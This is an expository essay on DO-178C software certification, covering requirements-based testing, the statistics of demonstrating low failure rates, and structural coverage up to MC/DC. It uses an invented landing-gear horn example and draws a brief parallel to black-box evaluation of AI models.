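# Requirements-based testing and structural coverage in avionics certification, and what the pairing implies for AI evaluation

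## How airborne software is approved

Developers of civil aircraft software normally obtain approval from aviation authorities by following DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Under this standard, a developer writes down what the software must do, derives tests from those requirements and shows that the software passes them. For more critical software, passing the tests is not enough, and the developer must also show how much of the code they exercised. The reason for this additional requirement is relevant to AI evaluation, because testers can judge a model by its answers without examining the machinery that produces them.

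### History and legal standing

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write the standard together and publish the same content under two numbers, DO-178C and ED-12C. The NASA researcher Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012), follows the standard's own appendix in dating the first edition to 1982, though RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981. Under that edition, developers classed software as critical, essential or non-essential. Under Revision A, published in 1985, they used three numbered levels. Revision B, a complete rewrite published in December 1992, introduced the five levels used today, A to E.

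The committee that produced DO-178C met from March 2005 to November 2011, and RTCA published the result that December. Its instructions were to keep the new edition compatible with DO-178B unless changes in technology or practice justified a departure, and to keep the objectives independent of any particular technology. An objective is a result the developer must demonstrate, such as that the finished program complies with its requirements. Developers have wide freedom in how they meet objectives, and may use activities other than those the standard describes if the certification authority agrees. Because DO-178C is an update rather than a second rewrite, most of what engineers wrote about DO-178B still applies to it.

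The law does not require anyone to use DO-178C. Manufacturers must comply with the airworthiness regulations, which for large airliners in the United States means Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised DO-178C in 2013. Its current circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance, but not the only one. An applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which requires an applicant who prefers another route to show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety and to get EASA's approval for each product.

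Both agencies let a company keep using its DO-178B processes for new software if the processes have no known deficiencies and the company has already used them for certified software of at least the same level. The company may not claim that the result satisfies DO-178C. No successor to DO-178C is close. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, the page of the group that now maintains these documents, lists revisions of three companion documents due in 2029 and 2030, but no new edition of ED-12C.

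### From the severity of a failure to a software level

The system safety assessment, rather than the software's developers, determines the software's level. In this assessment, engineers work out how each function of the aircraft could fail and what the failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. A function can fail by stopping or by giving wrong information, which is often worse because the crew may believe it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out five classes of failure condition, from catastrophic down to no safety effect. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the software's level depends on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft.

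| Level | Worst failure condition | Roughly what that means | An illustrative function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Computing control-surface commands in a fly-by-wire airliner |
| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injury to a few people | Advising pilots how to avoid another aircraft |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or a much heavier workload for the crew | Warning of terrain ahead |
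| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | Carrying routine text messages between crew and airline |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | Showing films to passengers |

The functions in the table are only typical examples, because the assessment applies to a particular design. The same function may be assigned a lower level in an aircraft that has an independent backup for it.

The level decides how much the developer must prove. In a later paper, *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway counts 71 objectives at level A and 69 at level B; level E has none. The level also decides how far the authority looks into the code. At level D the developer has to test the software only against its broad requirements, and the source code is not part of the type design data, the records that define the approved product (though the FAA can still ask to see it). Structural coverage analysis,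 which measures which code the tests exercised, begins at level C and becomes stricter at B and A. So for software whose failure would be minor, the regulator comes close to accepting tests against requirements as enough.

### One requirement, from the regulation to the test

The landing gear warning is a convenient example because it is a small function whose origin in law is easy to find. The current US rule, *§ 25.729 Retracting mechanism* in the eCFR, requires a continuous or repeated audible warning if the crew attempts to land when the gear is not locked down. The warning must come early enough for the crew to lock the gear or abandon the approach, and designers must keep false alerts to a minimum.

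No sensor on an aircraft measures an attempted landing, so the systems engineers have to write the system requirement in terms of quantities the aircraft can measure. Suppose they write that the horn shall sound when the aircraft is less than 800 feet above the ground, at least one thrust lever is at idle, and at least one leg of the landing gear is not locked down. (The figures and design are invented.) Suppose also that the safety assessment puts the function at level C.

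The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, which states what the program as a whole must do with its inputs and outputs. The program shall switch on the horn signal within half a second of the moment when the altitude signal reads below 800, either thrust-lever signal reads idle, and any of the three down-lock signals reads false. From that the team writes low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without asking for anything more. One of them defines a value called "gear safe", which is true only when the nose, left and right legs all report that they are locked. Another gives the exact combination of values that switches the horn on. The source code then follows almost word for word, here in the language Ada:

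```
gear_safe := nose_locked and left_locked and right_locked;
horn := (altitude < 800) and (left_idle or right_idle)
        and not gear_safe;
```

The match between requirement and code is seldom unique. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, give the case of a low-level requirement to set x to twice the input y. One programmer may write 2 * y, another y + y, and a third y / 0.5. The person who tests the requirement does not necessarily know which of these is in the program. (All of this presupposes that somebody writes the code from requirements, and regulators are preparing separate rules for components that a developer trains on data.)

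A compiler translates source code into executable object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. Holloway points out that the testing objectives concern this object code and its compatibility with the target computer. This makes sense because a compiler can introduce errors.

In requirements-based testing, the tester derives test cases from the requirement, not from the code. At 600 feet, with one lever at idle and the nose leg unlocked, the horn should sound within half a second. It should stay silent at 1,000 feet with everything else the same, and at 600 feet with all three legs locked. The tester takes each expected result from the requirement and writes it down before running any tests. Besides these normal cases, the developer must include robustness cases with abnormal inputs, such as a negative altitude or an altitude signal that drops out.

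None of the requirements so far covers that last case, a missing altitude, so the designer decides that the software will keep using the last valid reading. This is a derived requirement, one that comes from a design choice and does not trace directly to any higher-level requirement. If the altimeter fails permanently at 900 feet, the software will keep using 900 feet as the altitude, and the horn will stay silent all the way to the runway. To catch problems like this, the developer must send derived requirements back to the engineers responsible for system safety. They might allow the old reading for two seconds and then have the software treat the aircraft as low.

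If the programmer had put the same rule into the code without documenting it, the safety engineers would never have seen it. It probably would not have been tested either because, as Hayhurst and colleagues note, derived requirements without proper documentation are likely to have no requirements-based tests.

The developer maintains traceability, which means documenting links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. A reviewer can follow the links down from the system requirements to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested. The reviewer can also follow them up from a line of code to find the requirement it serves. If there is none, the line may be left over from earlier work, it may implement a requirement that somebody forgot to write, or it may be an unintended function, which is behaviour that no requirement covers.

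### Correct software and safe software

The example so far concerns only whether the software meets its requirements. DO-178C has little to offer on whether meeting them makes the aircraft safer. Its stated purpose does mention safety, and Holloway asks how it can legitimately do so. His answer is an inference that the standard implies but does not state. If the requirements include everything necessary for an adequate level of safety, then software that meets them provides that level of safety. Holloway accepts that correct software is not always safe. It can be treated as safe here only because the committee presumed that a separate safety process had already supplied complete requirements. He agrees with the common remark that DO-178C is, strictly, not a safety standard.

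As Holloway's later paper sets out, the presumption is that the safety process outside DO-178C is adequate, gives the software team every requirement the software must meet for the aircraft to be safe, and examines any new requirements that come up during development, as with the altimeter rule above. For the FAA, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the whole argument behind the standard, and they listed reliance on a separate safety process and reliance on system requirements as foundational.

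If the presumption fails, the horn can stay silent when it is needed. A crew landing in gusty weather might keep both thrust levers above idle until the wheels should touch. If the gear is up, the horn does not sound even below 800 feet, because the system requirement called for a lever at idle. The software correctly implements that requirement and passes every test, and the tests may well have run every line of it. Closer inspection of the code would not have helped, because the mistake is in the requirement, which the systems engineers wrote before there was any code. To prevent such mistakes, manufacturers use guidance for whole systems, chiefly the guideline ARP4754B. Even this leaves room for doubt about how to apply it, as SAE International's 42-page *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) shows.

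If the requirements are complete, the remaining task is to justify the belief that the software meets them. In a preliminary sorting of the 71 objectives at level A, Holloway put 21 in the main argument that the software is correct, 36 in a supporting argument about how much confidence that conclusion deserves, and the other 14 in context. He placed statement coverage, a demonstration that the tests ran every statement in the program, among the 36. A program can meet its requirements perfectly even if some of its statements never ran in a test, but knowing that all of them ran gives better grounds for believing that it does.

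### Evidence from outside and from inside

Engineers outside aviation often describe this difference with the terms "black-box" and "white-box". Black-box evaluation means judging a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs, as the tester of the horn did with the altitude and lever signals. White-box evidence comes from the system's internals, such as its source code. Hayhurst and colleagues observe that neither term appears in DO-178B, and they keep both out of their own tutorial. They object mainly to "white-box testing", which they think tends to obscure the necessary connection to requirements. Under DO-178B and DO-178C, the tests come from the requirements at every level, and the code is used to measure what those tests reached. A reader could take "white-box testing" to mean that someone reads the code and writes tests to fit it. Assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system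 has a stated property, can rest on both kinds of evidence.

Input-output evaluation is black-box evaluation applied to an AI model. The behaviour of such a model, for example one that answers questions in ordinary language, depends mostly on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Evaluators assemble inputs, which may be examination questions, programming tasks or attempts to provoke harmful answers. They run the model on these inputs, score each output against an answer key, a written rubric or an automatic check, and report a rate, such as the share of tasks completed or of dangerous requests refused. They do not need access to the weights or to the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Two models with entirely different internals would receive the same score if they produced the same outputs on the chosen inputs.

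## Why passing every requirements-based test is not enough

In requirements-based testing, the tester decides the expected results in advance and uses both normal inputs and abnormal ones, which are covered by robustness cases. The normal inputs come from the range the software should handle in service, including its edges. For the landing gear horn, they might include altitudes of 799 and 800 feet, because the correct answer changes between them.

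The developer then does requirements coverage analysis, which Hayhurst and colleagues describe as checking that every requirement has tests and that the tests include both normal and robustness cases. At levels A to C, the developer also checks the low-level requirements this way.

Requirements-based testing has several strengths. The tests follow from what users need, so passing them is evidence that the software does its job. Engineers can write the tests while programmers are still writing the code. Fixing the expected result in advance stops a tester from looking at the program's output and deciding that it seems about right. A finite list of requirements also keeps the work finite, whereas testing every possible input is usually impractical. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all would take about 585,000 years at a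 million tests a second.

Requirements-based tests are not enough on their own, because there are far too few of them to demonstrate the low failure rates that aircraft need, and because they check only the behaviour that somebody wrote down.

### How much testing a very low failure rate would take

Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that describing how often software fails requires probability, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a failure will next arrive. This uncertainty remains even though software does not wear out and a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until someone corrects the fault.

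Some critical equipment on civil aircraft must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to confirm a figure like this by testing. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They treated the program as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and has the same small probability p of failing on each. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is then

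1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A digital flight control program handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. To meet the target, the probability of failure on each input would have to be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If p stays constant, a program that only just meets the target runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing ten copies in parallel would cut the expected wait for the first failure to about 114,000 years, and even 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. An adequate test would take even longer, because these figures assume that testing stops at the first failure, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

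A long enough run of tests without a failure can support a claim that the probability of failure is low. If that probability were p, then N independent tests would all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 1% when N is about 4.6/p. After that many passes, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below p. For software that acts only on demand, Littlewood gives about 4,600 failure-free demands for a claim of one failure in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies the same factor to continuously running software, with hours in place of demands. A claim of one failure in a billion hours would require 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or more than half a million years.

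Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem with Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. In one of their simplest results, which Littlewood restates in a later paper, they found that a system that has run for some period without failing, such as a year of testing, has only an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. This follows if the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, because the chance of surviving t more hours after t₀ failure-free hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀.

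Counting earlier debugging as evidence does not make the required testing time practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to published data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. For one program, the trend reached the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years. The bugs that survive longest are the ones that rarely cause failures. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years. In a command and control system he also cites, raising the average time to the next failure by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing. The last correction may also have introduced a new fault, so he cautiously advises treating the corrected program as a new one and starting the count again.

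Engineers have also tried to get very high reliability by combining less reliable programs. Three teams write separate versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority output, so it fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. To show that a particular set of versions fails independently enough, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. Because such failures are so rare, this takes as long as testing the whole system.

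### When fewer tests are enough

Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that receives inputs rarely in service and can be tested on them quickly in a laboratory. The length of the test depends on how many inputs the software receives during a mission and how long each takes to test, so a short test of such software can represent many years of use. The table gives their expected test times for the same target, assuming each input takes a tenth of a second to test.

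| Rate of inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not think this would help with aircraft. Flight control software needs ten or more inputs a second, and testers cannot slow it down. Programs that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic. Checking each answer also takes time.

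The exception is useful in nuclear power, where the software that shuts down a reactor has to act only on the rare occasions when something goes wrong. At Sizewell B, a British reactor, the primary protection system was allowed to fail on one demand in 1,000 because other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system, stood behind it. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this figure with high confidence. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their original paper, had already denied that they set any fixed numerical limit. What a tester can claim depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but longer tests make doubts about the simulator,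 and about the automatic check on each answer, more important.

A modest amount of testing is also worth more if the assessor has some other reason to think that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a theory of certification on this idea. Let q be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and f the probability that it fails on a given flight if it is not. The probability of n flights without a failure is

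q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

This probability never falls below q, however large n becomes. If an assessor can justify a q of 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that the software will never fail in the life of the aircraft type. Failure-free flights give some protection in case the software does have a fault, because they are evidence that f is small.

Flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest using the test flights to support a prediction for only the first six months or so of service, with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

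Under this theory, feasible amounts of testing are useful, but only when combined with evidence that testing does not provide. The value of q comes mainly from examining the requirements, the code, and the links between them. That value is also uncertain, since Rushby and colleagues were still proposing experiments to find out what values certifiers could reasonably assign.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more recent, cautious method in which the assessor states only beliefs that have strong evidence behind them, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is below a certain value. Many complete sets of starting beliefs fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation. This worst-case probability rises as the software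 handles more demands without failing.

Their result assumes that test outcomes are independent, and they note that small departures from independence can matter significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this assumption. To that assessor, a long series of passes may show only that the runs were very similar, and after a certain point further passes can reduce confidence that the failure rate is below the required bound. This does not happen if the assessor thinks the software may be fault-free, because the absence of faults would also explain the passes. In the paper's example, the assessor gives a reactor protection system a 70% chance of being fault-free.

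DO-178C avoids these calculations. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote its warning that developing software to a given level does not imply any particular failure rate. The standard offers no guidance on using development measurements to predict software reliability, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini (2011) criticized the similar position in DO-178B, which they said amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, accepting another method that is also insufficient. The same criticism applies to structural coverage. The tests would take impossibly long, which is a reason to look for other evidence but does not show that measuring coverage provides the missing confidence.

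### Behaviour that no requirement describes

The argument about content applies even to software with a modest reliability target. Hayhurst and colleagues give three reasons why tests that cover every requirement may not test the software thoroughly.

The requirements and the design description may leave out some of what the code does. Programmers add counters, buffers and error handlers that nobody could have worked out from the top-level requirements. If nobody records a counter as a derived requirement, it will probably have no test, like the undocumented altimeter rule.

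The requirements may also be too coarse. Suppose one requirement is to compute the square root of any positive number to within 0.1%, and the programmer uses one method for numbers below 1,000 and another for the rest. A tester who reads only the requirement has no reason to try 999 and 1,001, or even to check that both methods run. Hayhurst and colleagues mention a program that monitors a stop light. It could decide that the red light is on by reading the red signal, or by checking that green and yellow are both off. The two checks agree in normal use but differ if the power fails and all three lights are dark.

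Requirements-based tests also cannot confirm that the software does nothing beyond what it should, because every test starts from a requirement and no requirement describes an unintended function. According to the official commentary that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, the committee drafting DO-178B recognised this weakness and chose structural coverage analysis as a technically feasible remedy.

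An example shows how well an unintended function can hide. Imagine that the landing gear program also reads a 32-bit number from the aircraft's data network. During early trials a programmer added a way to silence the horn and then forgot to remove it:

```
if bus_word = 16#5EED_1A7E# then
   horn := False;
end if;
```

The number can take 4,294,967,296 values, and only one of them silences the horn. A tester working from the requirements might try zero, the largest value and a few in between. Adding a million random values would give a 1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^1,000,000 chance of hitting the right one, or about 1 in 4,300. An even chance of finding the branch would require about 3 billion random tests. A tool that records which statements have run would list the middle line as never executed, even if no one had guessed the number.

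A million passes still support the claim, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about five random inputs in a million cause a failure, and for this program the claim is true. But the claim applies only to inputs drawn at random with equal probability. In service, the inputs come from other equipment, which might send the special value every day, or from a person who knows what that value does and sends it on purpose.

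A tester can try every input if the range is small enough. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a simple system for testing a control algorithm already in use. The system ran and checked 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would try every value of one 32-bit number in about five days and would be certain to find the branch. If the condition depended on two such numbers, the same machine would need about 57 million years.

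Testing every input shows whether a program is correct only if the program carries nothing over from earlier inputs. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run because its 16-bit counter returns to zero. They conclude that the usual statistical model, in which every run has the same chance of success, is wrong for most software. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that they misapplied the model, which requires the tester to define each trial properly and start it from the same known state.

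He is right about the statistics, and resetting the program before every trial would make the trials independent. But the results would then apply only to software that operators also reset in service. A black-box tester also may not be able to tell whether a reset has cleared everything. Ladkin's 2015 paper gives the example of Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers.

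Operating history can miss a rare branch too. Some critical software has a debug or maintenance mode that lets engineers inspect its internal data. A specific combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software does not perform its normal function until the mode is off. In Ladkin's example, the supplier's engineers know the combination but the customer may not. The supplier provides a long record of failure-free operation, which normally includes no use of the maintenance mode. The customer's inputs match those in the record, except that they occasionally include the combination that switches the mode on, and the software then fails. Ladkin concludes that customers must take literally the condition that past and future inputs have the same distribution, which makes it hard to give credit for operating history.

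He also describes software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. None of its functions needed a location, and the developer had tried to avoid depending on it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. This black-box test succeeded because the assessors had thought of the possibility and knew what conditions would reveal it, whereas nobody would have thought of trying the number that silences the horn.

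### Would better requirements close the gap?

Accident records give some support to the view that all these examples come from poor requirements, and that manufacturers should write better ones instead of measuring code. Daniels and Tudor (2022) say that no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed in an accident ascribed to DO-178B or DO-178C software failing to implement its requirements. In several accidents, however, the software correctly implemented unsafe requirements.

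An Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. The requirements allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear legs sensed the aircraft's weight. At São Paulo in 2007, the pilot of another A320 moved only one thrust lever into reverse, but the requirements allowed neither reverser to deploy until both levers were at idle or reverse. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the requirements caused the software to apply full nose-down trim after a sensor failed.

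These accidents are a strong argument for better requirements, and measuring more coverage would not have prevented them. They are much weaker evidence that inspecting the code is unnecessary. Developers of the more critical software under DO-178B and DO-178C had to do structural coverage analysis as well as requirements-based testing. The good record was achieved with both, and nobody knows what it would have been with requirements-based testing alone.

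Better requirements would improve some of the tests. More detail would lead a tester to try both square-root methods, and documenting the forgotten counter would lead to a test for it. But someone first has to notice that the detail or the counter is missing, and the most direct way to notice is to compare the requirements with the code. A list of requirements that omits the counter can look complete to someone who hasn't seen the code.

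Even if the requirements specified the correct output for every input, testers would probably miss the line that silences the horn. They would recognise the error if they saw it, but they would first have to try the number that triggers it, and the chance of doing so in a million random tests would still be about 1 in 4,300. Adding a requirement that the program do nothing else would not help, because confirming this by testing would mean trying every input.

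Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods as well as careful writing. This means stating requirements in a mathematical language and proving that the software meets them. They report a blind trial in 2018 on car software in which the organisers had planted 48 errors. A formal tool made by Tudor's company found all 48 and one more that nobody had planted. Human reviewers and a second tool also found the 48, but Daniels and Tudor say the formal tool was 60 to 80% faster.

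A sound proof that the code meets a complete specification would expose the hidden line because it would cover every input. But engineers can construct such a proof only by analysing the code, so this approach relies on the program's internals even more than coverage does. As Littlewood points out, a proof can also contain errors, and the specification can be wrong.

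## Structural coverage analysis, from statement coverage to MC/DC

Structural coverage analysis begins once the developer has tests for every requirement, including robustness cases. The developer runs these tests, records which parts of the code they exercise, explains why they missed any parts and resolves the cause. The analysis has no tests of its own. If the requirements-based tests already exercise as much of the code as is required for the software level, the developer doesn't need to write more.

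### Finding and resolving gaps

Coverage tools usually add probes to the program, small extra instructions that record each time the computer reaches them. An FAA study listed 30 commercial tools on sale in 2006. Most of them measured coverage of the source code, many by means of probes. Because probes change the program, testers usually run the same tests on the original program and compare the results. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that probes also take up memory and processor time that a flight computer may not have to spare. Hardware monitors don't change the program, but they generally detect the processor fetching an instruction, and modern processors fetch some instructions that they never execute.

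The testing company Rapita Systems lists four possible causes of a gap in the coverage record, each with its own remedy. The examples here are invented and concern the landing gear horn.

| Cause | Example | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement tells the program to treat a negative altitude as zero, but nobody tested a negative altitude. | Add a test of that requirement. |
| Missing requirement | The program ignores the down-lock signals for two seconds after power returns, because the switches give false readings at first. It needs this rule, but nobody wrote it down. | Write the requirement and test it. |
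| Extraneous or dead code | A branch silences the horn when a special number arrives from the data network. | Remove the code. |
| Deactivated code | The program also serves a larger aircraft with a fourth landing gear leg. The code for that leg never runs on this aircraft. | Justify keeping the code, and show that it cannot run by accident. |

The two-second rule in the table is a derived requirement, so the safety engineers have to review it before the developer can close the gap. In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage* (2001), the Boeing engineer Chilenski reports that undocumented decisions like this one were the most common problem. He concludes that coverage is most useful for checking and improving the development process, and less useful for finding errors in the product.

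DO-178C distinguishes extraneous code, which traces to no requirement, from dead code, which also cannot run. The branch that silences the horn is extraneous but not dead, because the special number triggers it.

A careful tester can still miss a test. Chilenski discusses a well-known exercise in which a program reads three lengths and reports whether they form a scalene, isosceles or equilateral triangle, or no triangle at all. The requirements describe checking first that the triangle is possible and then finding its type. A tester might reasonably try one impossible set of lengths, such as 1, 2 and 4. But a programmer may find the type first, in which case the program has a separate validity check for each type, and the tester's lengths reach only the check for scalene triangles. The same tests would have been enough if the program had checked validity first.

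### Why the tests must come from the requirements

The committee behind DO-178C explains the purpose of structural coverage analysis in a companion document, DO-248C, which includes a list of frequently asked questions. In its answer to question 43, it gives three purposes:

- to provide evidence that the developer verified the code structure to the degree required for the software level;
- to support a demonstration that the software has no unintended functions;
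- to establish how thorough the requirements-based tests were.

Holloway points out that the standard itself mentions only the thoroughness of the tests. The other two purposes appear only in the answer.

The tests show that the software performs its intended functions properly, and the coverage analysis shows that those tests reached and adequately tested all the existing code. Together, these results give more confidence that the software has no unintended functions. In a note to the answer, the committee adds that code counts as exercised only if it has run and someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to, so a test that runs every line but checks no results earns no credit.

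*Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007) describes the requirements and the program as two overlapping areas. Requirements that the program does not implement lie outside the overlap, and checking the tests against the requirements will generally find them. Functions that nobody specified also lie outside it, and structural coverage will generally find those. Developers need both analyses because each tends to miss what the other finds.

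Structural testing means writing tests from the source code. It would be an easier way to fill coverage gaps, because an engineer could work out which inputs reach an unexecuted line and add a test with those inputs. DO-178A, the 1985 edition, required structural testing without defining what kind was acceptable. DO-178B dropped structural testing, and the committee explains why in its answer to question 44. When coverage analysis reveals untested code, any additional test must come from a requirement.

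One reason is that a test written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer never implemented. Suppose the programmer forgets the right thrust lever:

```
horn := (altitude < 800) and left_idle and not gear_safe;
```

A tester can test everything in this line without seeing any sign that the right lever matters, but one who works from the requirement will set only the right lever to idle and find that the horn stays silent.

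The committee's other reason is that people who work from the code tend to accept its actual output as the expected result. If the programmer types 80 instead of 800, the tester may try 79 and 80 feet, see the horn sound at 79 and stay silent at 80, and record both results as correct. For the same reason, structural tests may miss simple coding errors. Hayhurst and colleagues think these tests can confirm, at most, that the object code and the processor carry out the source code properly.

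Chilenski expects engineers to be tempted to write tests from uncovered code. He argues that improving the requirements-based tests instead teaches them how the system is supposed to behave, whereas writing tests from the code shows them only how it does behave. Holloway objects to the phrase "MC/DC testing" and says that anyone who uses it is either speaking very loosely or does not know what they are talking about.

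In practice the two kinds of test can be similar. The horn's code closely follows its low-level requirements, so tests derived from either will look much the same. Deriving tests from the requirements is still useful if a second person has checked the low-level requirements against the high-level ones, because the expected results then come from a source other than the program.

### Statements and decisions

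The criteria for how much code the tests must exercise refer to conditions and decisions. A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no logical operator such as "and", "or" or "not". A decision is a true-or-false expression made up of one condition, or several joined by such operators. The correct line for the horn is one decision with four conditions: altitude below 800 feet, left lever at idle, right lever at idle, and gear safe.

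The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators, counts every true-or-false expression as a decision, including one that only assigns a value, as in the horn program. In a position paper that the FAA study summarises, CAST rejected some engineers' narrower reading of a decision as a point where the program chooses between two paths, such as an "if" statement.

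Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision to evaluate to both true and false, and the tests must use every entry and exit point in the program. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds that every condition must take both values and that the tests must show each condition independently affecting its decision's outcome. Multiple condition coverage is stricter and requires every possible combination of condition values within each decision.

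| What the tests must cover | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both outcomes of every decision | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The independent effect of every condition (MC/DC) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Every combination of conditions | No | No | No | No |
| Data and control coupling between components | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Level D requires no structural coverage. There is little official justification for the coverage required at higher levels. Holloway finds that the committee says only that it deemed statement coverage satisfactory for level C. For level B, it says it considered decision coverage sufficient for the greater hazard. His own, intuitive explanation is that running more of the code should justify more confidence that no errors remain.

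Statement coverage is easy to achieve. Any single test of the original horn program runs both statements and so gives 100% statement coverage, which is all the structural coverage the horn needs at level C. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the software testing author Glenford Myers, who called the criterion "so weak that it is generally considered useless", but they regard it as a minimum. Statement coverage does show that tests derived from the requirements can reach every statement.

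Decision coverage of the horn takes two tests. At 600 feet with the left lever at idle, the horn should sound if the nose leg is unlocked and stay silent if all three legs are locked. Across these two tests, each decision comes out both true and false. But the right lever never moves, so the program that ignores it would pass.

### How MC/DC works

The committee wanted developers of level A software to explore the logic fully but recognised that trying every combination was impractical. Holloway reports that it compromised on a method that engineers had adapted from the testing of electronic logic circuits and that three aircraft programmes had already used. This method, MC/DC, entered the standard with DO-178B in 1992. Chilenski and Miller (1994) published the first paper on it, *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*.

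The smallest useful example is the decision (A or B). For each criterion, the table shows a set of tests that would satisfy it and an error that those tests would miss. TF means that A is true and B is false.

| Criterion | Tests of (A or B) | An error the tests would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | TF, FF | The program uses A alone |
| Both values of every condition and decision | TT, FF | The program uses (A and B) |
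| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | The program is true only when exactly one of A and B is true |
| Multiple condition coverage | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

The MC/DC tests work in pairs, called independence pairs, each of which shows the effect of one condition. Between FF and TF, only A changes, and the outcome changes from false to true, so A must have caused the change. FF and FT show the same for B. FF belongs to both pairs, so three tests are enough for two conditions. However, these tests cannot distinguish "or" from "exclusive or" (xor), which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The two differ only for TT, which MC/DC does not require here.

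The savings are larger for the decision (A or B) and (C or D), which has 16 possible combinations. Hayhurst and colleagues find five tests, renumbered here from 1 to 5, that are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A | B | C | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | T | F |
| 2 | F | T | F | F | F |
| 3 | F | T | F | T | T |
| 4 | F | T | T | F | T |
| 5 | T | F | F | T | T |

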